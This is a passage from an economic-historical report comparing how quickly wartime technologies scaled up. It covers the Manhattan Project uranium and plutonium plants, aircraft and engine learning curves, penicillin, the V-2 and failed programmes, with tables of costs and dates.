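In April 1944, with Y-12 and K-25 both in trouble, Oppenheimer wrote to Groves suggesting that Abelson's slightly enriched uranium could feed Y-12. Groves sent a group to Philadelphia, liked their report and gave the H. K. Ferguson company 90 days to get a plant more than 20 times the size of Abelson's running at Oak Ridge. Gosling starts the 90 days on 27 September 1944, which is probably a slip for 27 June, since Groves saw the value of the idea at once and is unlikely to have waited five months.

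S-50 was making small amounts of enriched uranium during the winter of 1944–45, before Ferguson finished the whole plant in early 1945. Counting from June 1944, the plant took about nine months to complete. It cost under $16 million, about 3 percent of what K-25 cost.

S-50's speed owed much to earlier work by others. Abelson had already spent about four years on thermal diffusion, and K-25's nearly finished power station could supply the steam. Ferguson also had only to repeat one simple unit many times, and the plant never had to make finished bomb material. Groves was still building ahead of the evidence, since Abelson's own plant was not due to be complete until July when Oppenheimer wrote to Groves. Measured from 1940, thermal diffusion was no faster than its rivals.

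### Running the plants in series

By the winter of 1944–45, S-50 and K-25 could enrich uranium slightly, and Y-12 could enrich it to weapons grade, but only slowly. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy at Oak Ridge, therefore scheduled the plants so that slightly enriched uranium from S-50 and K-25 went into Y-12. Y-12 produced more from this uranium than it could have from natural uranium.

The managers approved K-25 in 1942 as a plant that would make finished material by itself. They turned to a combination of plants because in 1944 no single plant looked able to supply even one bomb by the following summer. In the spring of 1945 the finishing tracks at Y-12 were still the only equipment making weapon-grade uranium.

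Running the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in series worked because the product of one could serve as the raw material of another. The plants were therefore worth more together than their separate outputs would suggest, and even a half-successful plant was useful, which made the original gamble safer than it looked in 1942. Penicillin makers had a simpler safeguard, since surface and deep fermentation made the same drug and the War Production Board could add their output together. Plutonium production gained nothing from linking the uranium plants, because the reactors made a different material.

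### Building ahead of the science

Groves told DuPont to begin design and construction on 1 December 1942. The next day, Fermi's reactor in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Smyth considered many of the questions on the 1943 research list for plutonium to be whole fields of study that could have kept scientists busy for years.

Monthly spending figures show how much the project risked before it knew what would work. They come from the Atomic Energy Commission's history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, and a reader copied them into a comment on Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*. According to The President and the Bomb's *Hewlett and Anderson 1962*, the two historians had access to classified files, but Commission officials could alter what they wrote. This is more a reason for caution about their judgements of people and policy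 than about sums of money.

| By the end of | Spent so far | What the project still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| November 1942 | $15 million | A chain reaction, and any uranium-235 from gaseous diffusion |
| September 1943 | $192 million | A barrier for K-25, and any running plant |
| July 1944 | $881 million | A barrier for K-25, a running reactor at Hanford, and a bomb design that would work with plutonium |
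| August 1945 | $1,755 million | |

The project had spent half of its wartime total by the end of July 1944, when none of its plants was working as planned. The most serious problem that month was with plutonium. Los Alamos had just found that plutonium from a reactor would not work in the simpler of its two bomb designs. Hanford's plutonium would be useless unless the laboratory could perfect the harder design, which then seemed unlikely, and Hanford's first reactor was almost complete.

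The cost of this concurrency is harder to establish. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* takes the cost of each plant from Hewlett and Anderson but adds that yearly costs for each plant are apparently unknown, so the rework at Y-12 is not listed separately. Some of the waste can be identified. The project spent $27 million on plants to make heavy water, a possible substitute for graphite in the reactors, which Hanford's reactors turned out not to need. Designers also spent at least some time on the upper part of K-25 before cutting it.

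In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million. The three uranium plants cost just over $1 billion by the end of 1945, 10 to 20 times as much. The comparison is rough, and not all of the difference was waste, because the later total includes operating costs and Los Alamos had raised its estimate of the material needed.

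In the summer of 1944, Groves could count only on the uranium bomb. Cancelling the uranium plants then would have left the project depending on a plutonium bomb whose design was still unsolved. With hindsight, building only the Hanford plutonium plant would have been cheaper. Hanford cost $390 million and supplied the plutonium for the test in New Mexico in July 1945 and for the Nagasaki bomb, while the uranium plants cost two and a half times as much and supplied only the Hiroshima bomb.

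### Money and workers

Brookings lists the costs to the end of 1945, including both building and operating the plants.

| Item | Cost ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| K-25 | 512 | 27% |
| Y-12 | 478 | 25% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| S-50 | 16 | 1% |
| Oak Ridge headquarters, utilities and pilot reactor | 183 | 10% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Special materials, heavy water and overhead | 167 | 9% |
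| Total | 1,890 | |

The four plants accounted for 74 percent of the spending, and Oak Ridge and Hanford as a whole for 84 percent. Research and the bomb laboratory together accounted for about 8 percent. That 8 percent understates the role of invention, because the cost of a plant includes designing it, testing it and rebuilding the parts that failed. Gosling's figure of $2.2 billion by the end of the war is too high, and matches Hewlett and Anderson's total to the end of 1946.

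Brookings puts spending on the Manhattan Project to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 prices, less than a third of what the United States spent on tanks. Using the army's once-secret personnel records, Wellerstein finds that the workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, about a tenth of the peak at the main aircraft contractors. Most of these people were building or running the plants. Los Alamos and neighbouring sites never had more than a couple of thousand.

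Manhattan Project contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 of them came before the bombings, though he counts anyone who left and returned as two people. Turnover among construction workers averaged 20 percent a month at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge. At those rates, a contractor had to hire the equivalent of its whole workforce every five or six months to keep it the same size. Hanford's construction workers most often gave illness as their reason for leaving, and many cited poor working or living conditions. Turnover was only 6.6 percent among Oak Ridge's plant operators, whose skills were harder to replace.

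### The five dates

| Date | Y-12 | K-25 | S-50 | Hanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First working device | Early 1942, at Berkeley | None before the decision to build | By early 1943, in navy experiments | 2 December 1942, in Chicago |
| Decision to mass-produce | November–December 1942 | November–December 1942 | Probably June 1944 | 1 December 1942 |
| First production unit | October 1943; second track January 1944 | Early 1945 | Winter of 1944–45 at the latest | 27 September 1944 |
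| Design freeze | 17 March 1943, but changes continued | None until engineers settled the barrier in 1944 | In effect, at the order | February 1943 for the type of reactor |
| First quantity sufficient for a weapon | By late July 1945, jointly with K-25 and S-50 | By late July 1945, jointly | By late July 1945, jointly | By mid-July 1945 |

The dates in the last row are the latest possible, inferred from when the bombs exploded. By those dates, the plants had produced the first weapon's worth of plutonium about 31 months after the decision to build, and the first weapon's worth of uranium after about 32. Ford took a similar 33 months to reach volume production of the B-24, but it was then making more than 200 bombers a month, while the atomic plants had made enough material for only one bomb of each kind. Roosevelt had agreed to pursue the bomb by 19 January 1942, and counting from then would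 make the interval 42 months.

Some early forecasts of when an atomic bomb would be ready were too optimistic. In July 1941 a British committee estimated about two years. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944. Yet an American committee had warned Bush in May 1941 that there would be no bomb before 1945, which disappointed him. By December 1942 he had moved his own forecast to the first half of 1945, only weeks too early. In August 1944, when none of the plants was yet working as planned, Groves promised a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945. American forces dropped it on Hiroshima five days after that date.

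## Learning curves of new and established products

By August 1945 the Manhattan Project had made enough material for only a few bombs, too few to show whether production was getting cheaper with practice. Factories that made thousands of planes or engines did provide that evidence. A new technology that reached volume production late could still catch up if its labour and cost per unit then fell faster than those of established designs.

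### Airframes and ships

Economists built much of the theory of learning curves on American wartime aircraft. *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) reports that Alchian's 1963 study covered 22 types of plane and found that the direct labour in each plane fell regularly as cumulative output of its type grew. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) used 152 monthly records of labour hours, 124 for aircraft, 23 for Ford products and 5 for ships. In its simplest calculation, labour per unit fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, the same rate that Wright had reported for aeroplanes in 1936.

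The Liberty ship became a second standard example. In 1965, Rapping attributed most of the fall in labour per ship to practice. Lafond and colleagues report that Thompson later collected better figures on the yards' equipment and found that Rapping had greatly overestimated learning, because much of the saving came from additional cranes, machines and buildings. Thornton and Thompson then extended the data to 57 types of ship and found that yards also learned from building other types and from the experience of other yards, although the size of the gain depended on how it was measured. A learning rate for one type of ship in one yard therefore reflects several causes. Searle had noticed in 1945 that the rate varied more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that management mattered more than design.

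### Experience or the passage of time

In peacetime, a factory's cumulative output usually grows steadily over time. When costs fall, economists therefore cannot easily tell whether the factory learned by making more or gained from better tools and materials that would have arrived anyway. Low costs can also cause high output, because cheaper products sell better.

Armies in wartime bought what they needed with little regard to price, so falling costs probably had little effect on their orders. Those orders also rose, levelled off and fell, which helps separate the effect of total output from that of the current production rate. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even then, which suggests that total output mattered more than the current rate.

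Lafond and colleagues add a time term to the usual learning curve:

c = c(1) × n^(-b) × e^(-at)

Here n is the number of units made so far, t is the time in months, and a is the rate at which cost would fall even if the factory made nothing. They estimated a and b from the changes in cost and n between successive dates. The table gives their values of b as learning rates.

| Data | Learning rate if only experience counts | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall due to the trend |
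|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 monthly records | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 munitions, each at two dates | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven branches of army supply | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The first figure is 16 percent, not 20, because it comes from month-to-month changes, which the three economists trust more than comparisons of levels. In the labour data, hours fell by about 2.2 percent a month, or 23 percent a year, from the time trend alone. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concludes that overall, experience and time mattered about equally.

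The evidence is strongest for labour hours. In the contract price data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch of supply has its own time trend. The researchers also had no monthly figures for research spending, so part of the saving they attribute to time or experience may be due to engineers' work. Still, between a third and three-fifths of the saving seems to have come from causes that making more units could not speed up.

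### Plants under pressure

Officials tended to give orders to plants they expected to deliver, which distorts simple learning curves. For *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) digitised monthly reports from 61 American aircraft plants making 83 models. The plants that had built the most by the end of the war in Europe were already more productive than the others 16 months earlier, so their experience was partly a result of their efficiency.

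To get round this, Ilzetzki looked at how many planes of the same broad type, such as bombers or trainers, all the other plants were making each month. Strategy decided whether the country needed more bombers or more fighters, so a surge across a whole type was unlikely to reflect the efficiency of any one plant. A 1 percent increase in a plant's orders from such a surge raised its output per hour of labour by about a third of a percent within a year. If the same relationship held for a doubling of orders, labour per plane would fall by about 21 percent, which is close to Wright's figure, but the estimate describes much smaller changes. The method also cannot separate the benefit of experience from that of a higher current rate of output.

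Plants that were already working their machines and staff hard gained 60 to 100 percent more from extra orders than plants with slack. They were more likely to adopt assembly-line methods and better at limiting absenteeism, and they outsourced about 10 percent of their production hours in the six months after a surge in orders. Ilzetzki attributes this to managers looking for better methods when they have no spare capacity. He compares plants with one another, so his results leave out any progress they all shared.

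### The Ju 88 and the "armament miracle"

Albert Speer became German armaments minister in February 1942, and by July 1944 his ministry's index of arms output had more than tripled. The arms workforce grew by only 30 percent over the same period, by a common estimate. Many historians therefore credited Speer's reforms with more than doubling output per worker.

The historian Lutz Budraß and colleagues measured productivity growth from the yearly audits of seven German aircraft firms, which made up about half of the industry. Most of the firms built the Ju 88, a twin-engined bomber. Value added per production worker grew by 17.3 percent in both 1938 and 1939, 9.2 percent in 1940 and 6 percent in 1941, but by less than 4 percent a year in 1942 and 1943. The industry had used fixed-price contracts, one of the reforms credited to Speer, since 1937. After 1941 output rose mainly because firms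 had more workers and machines and used them more fully.

Speer's index also made his record look better than it was, because it used two months of weak output as its baseline and included repaired aircraft and weapons from occupied countries. The audits are strong evidence about aircraft production, but the three historians accept that other arms industries may have developed differently.

The Ju 88's learning curve was steep at first. An average plane took 100,000 hours of labour in October 1939, 15,317 in August 1941 and, at Junkers, only about 7,000 by the end of the accounting year 1942/43. There is no count of planes built by each of these dates, but the total by September 1944 was some 14,000. At a learning rate of 20 percent, a fall from 100,000 hours to 7,000 would require cumulative output to grow about 3,900-fold, so the firms could have completed no more than three or four planes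 by October 1939. Junkers had started series production by early 1939, so they had probably built more than that, which would put the learning rate above 20 percent. The first figure may also include a lot of time wasted in half-ready factories.

Few workers stayed long enough to learn much. Each year, new hires made up about 40 percent of Junkers' workforce, and the company lost between a fifth and a third or more of its workers. Budraß and colleagues conclude that managers did most of the learning, by introducing assembly lines and parts that fitted without filing. At Siebel, final assembly of a Ju 88 took an average of 9 workers in 1941 and 2.2 in 1943.

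Forced labourers made up a growing share of the workforce. By March 1944, concentration-camp prisoners were 53 percent of production workers at Heinkel's Oranienburg plant, where productivity had fallen after the government repeatedly changed what the plant had to make.

### Turbojets and piston engines

The best comparison between a new principle and an old one comes from aero-engines. Atkinson and Harris (1963) analysed labour hours for two British turbojets in *Statistical Parameters in Planning Aero-Engine Production*, a College of Aeronautics report. They describe one as made under wartime conditions, probably during the Second World War. Its total direct labour per engine fell by about 13 percent with each doubling of output, apparently over the first hundred or so engines. Across both turbojets, the typical reduction per doubling was 12 percent for machining parts and 16 percent for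 assembly.

The same report reproduces an October 1944 German Air Ministry chart of labour hours for its piston engines. The hours closely fit a learning rate of 15 percent. Labour hours on the turbojets therefore fell no faster with each doubling of cumulative output than those on piston engines, and on the wartime turbojet they may have fallen slightly more slowly. One or two engines are a small sample, and the British and German factories differed in many ways besides what they made.

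The 700 hours that Giffard reports for the Jumo 004 are hard to interpret without knowing which engine in the production run they describe. If the figure applies to roughly the 6,000th engine, and Junkers learned at the 15 percent rate typical of German piston engines, the hundredth would have taken about 1,800 hours, more than the 1,250 needed for the most efficiently built BMW piston engines. If the 1,000th engine already took 700 hours, the 6,000th would have taken about 460 at the same rate. The jet's labour advantage may therefore have appeared only after Junkers had built several hundred.

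Atkinson and Harris also measured how fast British factories built up output of turbojets in the early 1950s, when the jet was an established type. They studied nine production runs at seven factories, and five of the runs were of the same engine. Monthly output rose along an S-shaped curve and usually peaked 15 to 21 months after the first engine, most often at 18, though one run took 33. By their fitted curves, output reached half its peak, the definition of volume used here, after 8 to 12 months in eight of the runs and after 22 months in the slowest.

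Junkers took 14 to 18 months to go from its first production engines in mid-1943 to volume production, but only three to six months from June 1944, when the engine was ready for the production line. The slower start is consistent with an unfinished design holding back production. The later climb was faster than any in the British sample, but Junkers also had idle workers and the pressure of a collapsing front. American turbojets of the 1940s took an average of 17.6 months to go from first test to peak output. The range across 11 engines was 5 to 35 months, which makes it hard to estimate precisely how much faster an established jet could ramp up.

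### Penicillin, the V-2 and the magnetron

Penicillin has no series of labour hours, but the 7- to 21-fold fall by mid-1944 in the broth needed for a million units gives a rough learning rate. American firms had by then made roughly 300 billion units in all. The answer depends on how much they had made when the improvement began:

| Assumed starting total | Growth in cumulative output | Value of b | Learning rate |
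|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion units, about the total by mid-1943 | 300-fold | 0.34 to 0.53 | 21–31% |
| 0.1 billion units, enough for about 100 patients | 3,000-fold | 0.24 to 0.38 | 15–23% |

Each value of b is the logarithm of the improvement divided by the logarithm of the growth in output. The smallest value in the first row, for example, is ln 7 / ln 300. The smaller starting total fits the record better, because firms had already improved their yields before mid-1943. But laboratories would have found some of the better moulds however much penicillin the factories had produced. The figures in litres also leave out the labour and equipment needed to purify the drug.

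The V-2's price is even weaker evidence of learning. The army agreed it before Mittelwerk had assembled any rockets, so it cannot show whether the thousandth rocket took less work than the hundredth. Spencer's stamping method removed most of the machining from magnetron production at once, so a learning curve fitted across that change would make a single invention look like gradual improvement.

### Units that nobody counted

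A learning rate depends on where the count of units starts. Suppose a workshop builds 50 prototypes by hand, and labour per unit then falls by 20 percent over the next 50 units, made in a factory. If the count includes the prototypes, output has doubled about once and the learning rate is about 20 percent. If the count starts in the factory, the same fall covers more than five doublings and the learning rate is 4 percent. The starting point matters most for new technologies, because their prototypes are numerous compared with early output. Peenemünde had built at least 250 V-2s, while Mittelwerk assembled 50 in its first month.

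The estimated learning rate for American aircraft depends heavily on when the count of planes built begins. Airframe weight delivered per employee rose from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944). Counting from 1940, the cumulative number of planes built rose about 32-fold over that period, which gives a learning rate of 26 percent. Including the roughly 60,000 planes the country had built before the war cuts the growth to less than fourfold and raises the learning rate to 54 percent. That rate is far too high to be credible, so experience with the biplanes of the 1920s was probably of little use in building a B-24.

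Lafond and colleagues assumed that every aircraft model began with earlier experience equal to 20 percent of its wartime output. Factories built 680 P-61 night fighters, so the P-61 was assumed to start with the experience of building 136 aircraft. This assumption describes new models poorly, though it may be reasonable on average. Under other assumptions about earlier experience, the time trend often accounted for a larger share of the fall in cost, up to about 70 percent.

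### Changes to the design

Junkers' accounts show how far an engineering change can set back learning. In the accounting year 1940/41, the company switched from the A-5 version of the Ju 88 to the A-4. Labour costs per plane rose 59 percent, from 13,497 marks in the cheapest A-5 batch to 21,481 in the most expensive A-4 batch. Within the same year they fell to 12,467 marks, below the lowest A-5 figure. Average labour hours at the firms building the Ju 88 returned to their earlier trend within a few months, by June 1941.

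The Ju 88's setback was short because the two versions had much in common. Heinkel made larger changes at its Oranienburg plant, which moved from building complete bombers to Ju 88 wings, then to a new heavy bomber, and finally to assembling fighters. Output per worker fell during each of the first two changes. A learning curve for only the first version of a product omits these setbacks, while a single curve for all versions understates the rate of learning on each.

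### Prices and labour costs

Prices followed costs slowly. The German aviation ministry fixed the price of a Ju 88 for six batches at a time, so Junkers kept the savings as profit until the next cut. A price series would fall in steps that came after the improvements. In 1942 the ministry expected labour costs for wing sets at Siebel to level off, but they fell by another 25 percent or so over four batches. American prices are also hard to interpret, because the government preferred fixed prices for familiar products but paid the makers of new ones their costs plus a fee, and it later reclaimed about $3 billion by renegotiating contracts. Prices of new and established products are therefore not directly comparable.

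Labour hours are also a poor proxy for total cost. Labour made up only about 8 percent of what Junkers spent on an early Ju 88 A-5, against 72 percent for materials and bought-in parts. Between 1940/41 and 1942/43 the labour cost of a Ju 88 fell by 60 percent, but its total cost fell by only 33 percent.

### Did new products learn faster?

| Product | What fell | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| American aircraft, ships and vehicles | Labour hours | 14–20% |
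| German piston engines | Labour hours | 15% |
| 523 American munitions | Unit cost | 4–7% |
| Ju 88, a new model on known principles | Labour hours | Probably above 20% |
| British wartime turbojet | Labour hours | 13% |
| Penicillin | Litres of broth per million units | 15–31% |

Only the piston engines and the turbojet are close to directly comparable, and their learning rates are about the same. The penicillin figures, which may look better, measure a single input that scientists were deliberately trying to reduce. On this evidence, neither labour nor cost fell noticeably faster with each doubling of output when a product used a new principle.

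New products doubled their cumulative output more often than established ones. At a learning rate of 15 percent, labour per Jumo 004 would have fallen by 62 percent between the 100th engine and the 6,000th. At the same rate, Packard would have cut labour per Merlin by only 33 percent between its 10,000th engine and its last, the 54,714th, although it built more than seven times as many engines in that span.

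## Setting the ramps side by side: start dates, small bases and failed programmes

Manufacturers learned at about the same rate on new products as on established ones, so any disadvantage of novelty should appear in how long the new products took to arrive. The table compares the five dates for each new technology with those for three established designs. For uranium and plutonium, the last column gives the latest date by which the plants had made enough for one bomb. The uranium row uses Y-12's dates because Y-12 started first and finished enriching the material from the other two Oak Ridge plants.

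| Product | First working device | Decision to mass-produce | First production unit | Design freeze | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | May 1940 | December 1941 | During 1943; deep tanks March 1944 | None | About December 1944 |
| Cavity magnetron | February 1940 | Second half of 1940 | August 1940 | None | After December 1941 |
| SCR-584 radar (mounting) | May 1941 | Probably first half of 1942 | December 1942 | None by August 1943 | June 1943 |
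| Jumo 004 jet engine | October 1940 | May 1943 | Mid-1943 | In effect June 1944 | September–December 1944 |
| V-2 | October 1942 | December 1942 | January 1944 | None | May 1944 |
| Fluid cracking | August 1940 | May 1940 | May 1942 | Mid-1941 for Model I | Late 1943 to end of 1944 |
| Uranium (Y-12) | Early 1942 | November–December 1942 | October 1943 | March 1943, but changes continued | July 1945 |
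| Plutonium (Hanford) | December 1942 | December 1942 | September 1944 | February 1943 for the reactor type | July 1945 |
| *Liberty ship* | Before 1941 | January 1941 | December 1941 | In effect January 1941 | Second half of 1942 |
| *Packard Merlin* | 1933 | September 1940 | August 1941 | None | August 1942 to late 1943 |
| *B-24 at Willow Run* | December 1939 | Early 1941 | May 1942 | Standard model, altered in batches | About the end of 1943 |

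Established designs are in italics. The next table turns these dates into months.

| Product | First working device to volume | Decision to volume | First production unit to volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 55 | 36 | 9 from deep tanks, 12–23 from surface culture |
| Cavity magnetron | More than 22 | More than 12 | More than 16 |
| SCR-584 radar (mounting) | 25 | 12–17 | 6 |
| Jumo 004 jet engine | 47–50 | 16–19 | 14–18 |
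| V-2 | 19 | 17 | 4 |
| Fluid cracking | 39–52 | 42–55 | 18–31 |
| Uranium (Y-12) | 40–42 | 32 | 21 |
| Plutonium (Hanford) | 31 | 31 | 10 |
| *Liberty ship* | Unknown | 18–23 | 7–12 |
| *Packard Merlin* | 9–10 years | 23–39 | 12–28 |
| *B-24 at Willow Run* | 48 | 33 | 19 |

### How the start date changes the ranking

The new technologies and the established designs both took a median of 31 months from the decision to volume production. These medians use the midpoint of each range and leave out the magnetron, whose volume date is only a lower bound. Without the two bomb materials, the median for the new technologies falls to 17 or 18 months, shorter than the time for any of the three established designs. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that novelty did not slow the scale-up.

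One reason is that governments ordered some new products late. The German Air Ministry waited 31 months after the Jumo 004's first test run before making its decision, so the engine is among the quickest products counted from the decision and among the slowest counted from the test run. Standard Oil's board, by contrast, approved a full-size fluid cracking plant before the pilot plant worked properly, so the wait for volume production is longer counted from the decision than from the first working device.

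The first working device is also an inconsistent starting point. For the V-2 it means a complete flight, but for the Jumo 004 it means a run on a test stand. Counted from its first flight in March 1942, the Jumo took 30 to 33 months instead of 47 to 50. The Merlin looks slowest of all because it first ran seven years before anyone asked Packard to build it.

Penicillin has the widest spread:

| Starting point | Time to volume |
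|---|---|
| Fleming's discovery, 1928 | 16 years |
| Oxford's tests on mice, May 1940 | 55 months |
| Agreement of four drug firms, December 1941 | 36 months |
| War Production Board's programme, mid-1943 | About 18 months |
| Pfizer's deep tanks, March 1944 | 9 months |

All five figures are correct. Counting from 1928 supports the claim that science takes decades to reach the factory, while counting from March 1944 supports the claim that industry can make anything in a year. The start date that matters to a customer is the decision to mass-produce, but the time counted from it means little unless the reader also knows how finished the product was when the order came.

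### Growth from almost nothing

New products nearly always start from a small base, which inflates their growth ratios. American firms made about 10 million units of penicillin a month in 1941 and 40 million a month in 1942, according to Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022). Output quadrupled in a year, but a severe case of blood poisoning took about a million units, so a month's output was enough for about 40 such patients, up from 10.

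The same problem distorts the later figures. Gross and Sampat give 117.5 billion units for June 1944 and nearly 650 billion for June 1945, which supports reading the earlier figure of 646 billion as a monthly total. With the 0.425 billion of June 1943, these figures cover two years of growth.

| Period | Output multiplied by | Doubling time | Increase in monthly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1943 to June 1944 | 276 | 1.5 months | 117 billion units |
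| June 1944 to June 1945 | 5.5 | 4.9 months | 529 billion units |

By ratio the first year was far more impressive, yet the industry added more than four times as much monthly output in the second. (Gross and Sampat date the 425 million units to December 1943, which is probably a slip for June. Steady growth from June 1943 to the 40 billion units of March 1944 implies about 9 billion in December, and it also reproduces the known total of 21 billion for the year.)

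This report defines volume as half of peak output. Counting the months taken to reach it avoids dividing by a very small starting output, but the result still depends on when the count starts. A stricter measure counts only the months from a tenth of peak output to half, which leaves out the period when a factory was making very little. By that measure, Chrysler's mounting for the SCR-584 took one month, the V-2 three, penicillin eight and the B-24 at Willow Run ten.

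Output of the new products still rose faster than output of the bomber, so a small base does not explain all of their speed. Most of their delay came before output began to rise. The comparison is rough, since the V-2s of early 1944 left the factory without wiring, the B-24 figures probably include kits, and the mounting was only one part of a radar.

Output can also be compared with demand. In the spring of 1943 the US Army arranged to buy 150 million units of penicillin a week, according to HistoryNet. National output that June was about 100 million units a week, two-thirds of the order. A year later output had multiplied 276 times, but Time reported that it was still far behind demand. In January 1944 the authorities had predicted that supply would meet every need by June, but doctors were finding new uses for the drug faster than firms could increase production.

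Measured against their target, American aircraft factories did well. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) says people thought Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes a year was unrealistic. Factories had reached that rate by November 1942, 30 months after his call. V-2 production never reached its target of 900 a month, peaking at 77 percent of it.

Stated needs are not neutral either, because the people who state them are bargaining. For the last quarter of 1943, American agencies asked the War Production Board for 27.5 percent more carbon steel than it expected mills to produce, partly because they knew the board would cut whatever they requested (Landon-Lane and Rockoff 1996, *The Paradox of Planning*).

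Their paper also shows that yearly figures can hide when growth happened. Munitions output grew by 78 percent between 1942 and 1943, and many historians credited the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed steel, copper and aluminium. But monthly figures show that output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. The volume dates for the Liberty ship and the Merlin could likewise be wrong by several months, because they rest on yearly figures and averages.

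### Programmes that never delivered

Every product in the tables reached volume production or, for the two bomb materials, yielded enough for a weapon. That success is probably one reason historians wrote enough about each to date its ramp. The tables are therefore prone to selection bias, because they leave out wartime programmes that were comparably urgent but delivered nothing useful before the war ended.

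| Programme | Effort | Dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical synthesis of penicillin | Nine American firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture, alongside British laboratories | Contracts from late 1943; ended after fermentation succeeded | Traces of the drug |
| American gas centrifuge | Teams at two universities, the manufacturer Westinghouse and a pilot plant | 1940 to January 1944 | Two machines running in the pilot plant |
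| Wasserfall anti-aircraft missile | More than 1,000 people at Peenemünde | About 1943 to February 1945 | About 35 test launches |
| Type XXI submarine | Inland steel firms and three shipyards | 1943 to May 1945 | 118 boats, of which two went on combat patrols |
| *Liberty ships at the Higgins yard* | Order for 200 ships and a new yard in New Orleans | March to July 1942 | No ships |

Chemists hoped to make penicillin from simpler chemicals, without mould, and some promised results within months. Swann (1983), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, cites a participant's claim that at least 1,000 chemists took part. Merck's chemists reported a product with some penicillin activity in January 1944, and a group at Oxford did the same two months later, but neither could make more than traces. *Time* reported after the war that a team at Cornell's medical centre in New York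 had finally produced crystals of one type of penicillin. The first complete, planned synthesis came in 1957.

The effort to synthesise penicillin produced a 1,120-page summary of work by 23 laboratories, *The Chemistry of Penicillin* (Clarke, Johnson and Robinson, 1949), and contributed to the altered penicillins of the 1950s. During the war it may have done some harm, because drug firms were reluctant to build fermentation plants that a chemical process might soon make worthless. Gross and Sampat call that effect alleged, and nobody seems to have measured it.

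The centrifuge was an early favourite for separating uranium. It was not chosen for a full-size plant in November 1942, but research continued on a small budget until Groves ended it on 19 January 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*. Gross and Sampat date its end to the spring of 1943, perhaps because it was no longer a serious contender by then. Reed, in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, found in the army's files that engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed by early 1944. The wartime programme failed because the method needed more time than the war allowed, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that it later became the most efficient way to separate uranium.

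The V-2's engineers also developed Wasserfall, a guided missile for shooting down bombers. The two programmes were not independent because they shared staff and test stands, and the V-2 programme may have progressed faster partly by taking resources from Wasserfall.

The Type XXI had a streamlined hull and much larger batteries than earlier submarines, so it could travel fast under water for longer. It was a new model based on known principles, like the B-29. Germany ordered it without building a prototype. Inland factories made the hull in sections, many of which fitted badly when the shipyards joined them, and the finished boats needed long repairs and trials. Neither of the two that went on patrol sank a ship.

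Even the Type XXI counts as a successful ramp under the definition of volume used here, because yards delivered more than 100 boats and output must have passed half its peak at some point.

Programmes to build established designs could fail too. Andrew Higgins, a New Orleans boatbuilder known for landing craft, won an order in March 1942 to build Liberty ships on an assembly line. The Maritime Commission cancelled it in July because steel was short. Other yards built thousands of the same ship, so the design was not the cause. By contrast, the synthetic penicillin and centrifuge programmes stopped mainly because their developers had not solved the technical problems in time.

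### How far the failures change the result

The seven new technologies with usable dates took a median of 31 months to go from decision to volume production. Adding synthetic penicillin, the centrifuge and Wasserfall as programmes that never reached volume raises the median only to about 34 months, although they make up three of the ten. With four more such failures, half the programmes would never have reached volume, and a typical waiting time would mean little.

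Nobody knows how many other programmes failed. These three are well known to historians because they were large or because the idea worked later. Hundreds of smaller failures probably left only a final report.

The American uranium and plutonium programme offers a rare, nearly complete list of competing methods, including the ones that were dropped. In May 1942 it had what one historian called "five horses running neck and neck": the centrifuge, gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation, and reactors using either graphite or heavy water. Three of the five delivered material for a bomb by the summer of 1945, while managers gave up the centrifuge and the heavy-water reactor. The list omits thermal diffusion, which the government's committee had already rejected but which later proved useful in the S-50 plant.

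Funders also selected among programmes at the start. Most of the American research discussed here came under the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime agency led by Vannevar Bush, or its predecessor. Gross and Sampat explain that OSRD favoured applied work on existing science over basic research. James Conant, one of its leaders, wrote that the time for basic research was before a crisis. The funded programmes were therefore already closer to success than new ideas in general.

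### Other differences between the programmes

Penicillin and the SCR-584 reached volume production after the worst shortages in the United States had passed. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute the declines that followed to falling orders, not a lack of capacity. The War Production Board called 1944 the first year in which materials and factories were largely under control. Ford, by contrast, was fitting out Willow Run in 1941 and 1942, when machine tools were scarce. New technologies tended to be ready later, when shortages had eased, so their production ramps look faster than they would have been in 1941.

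Penicillin also benefited from priority for materials. BusinessWeek reported that by September 1943 the War Production Board's chemicals division had won a top priority rating for new penicillin plants. Fluid cracking plants and shipyards had to compete for steel when many contractors also held high ratings.

Bombing and limited national resources worked against the two German products. American factories faced no air raids, and in 1944 the United States made more than one and a half times as many combat munitions, by value, as all the Axis countries together. The V-2 and the Jumo 004 still look quick in the table, partly because their customers accepted lower quality. If the V-2's ramp is measured to the army's first combat firing, in September 1944, it took almost 21 months from the decision instead of 17. The Luftwaffe's relaxed standards helped the Jumo in a similar way.

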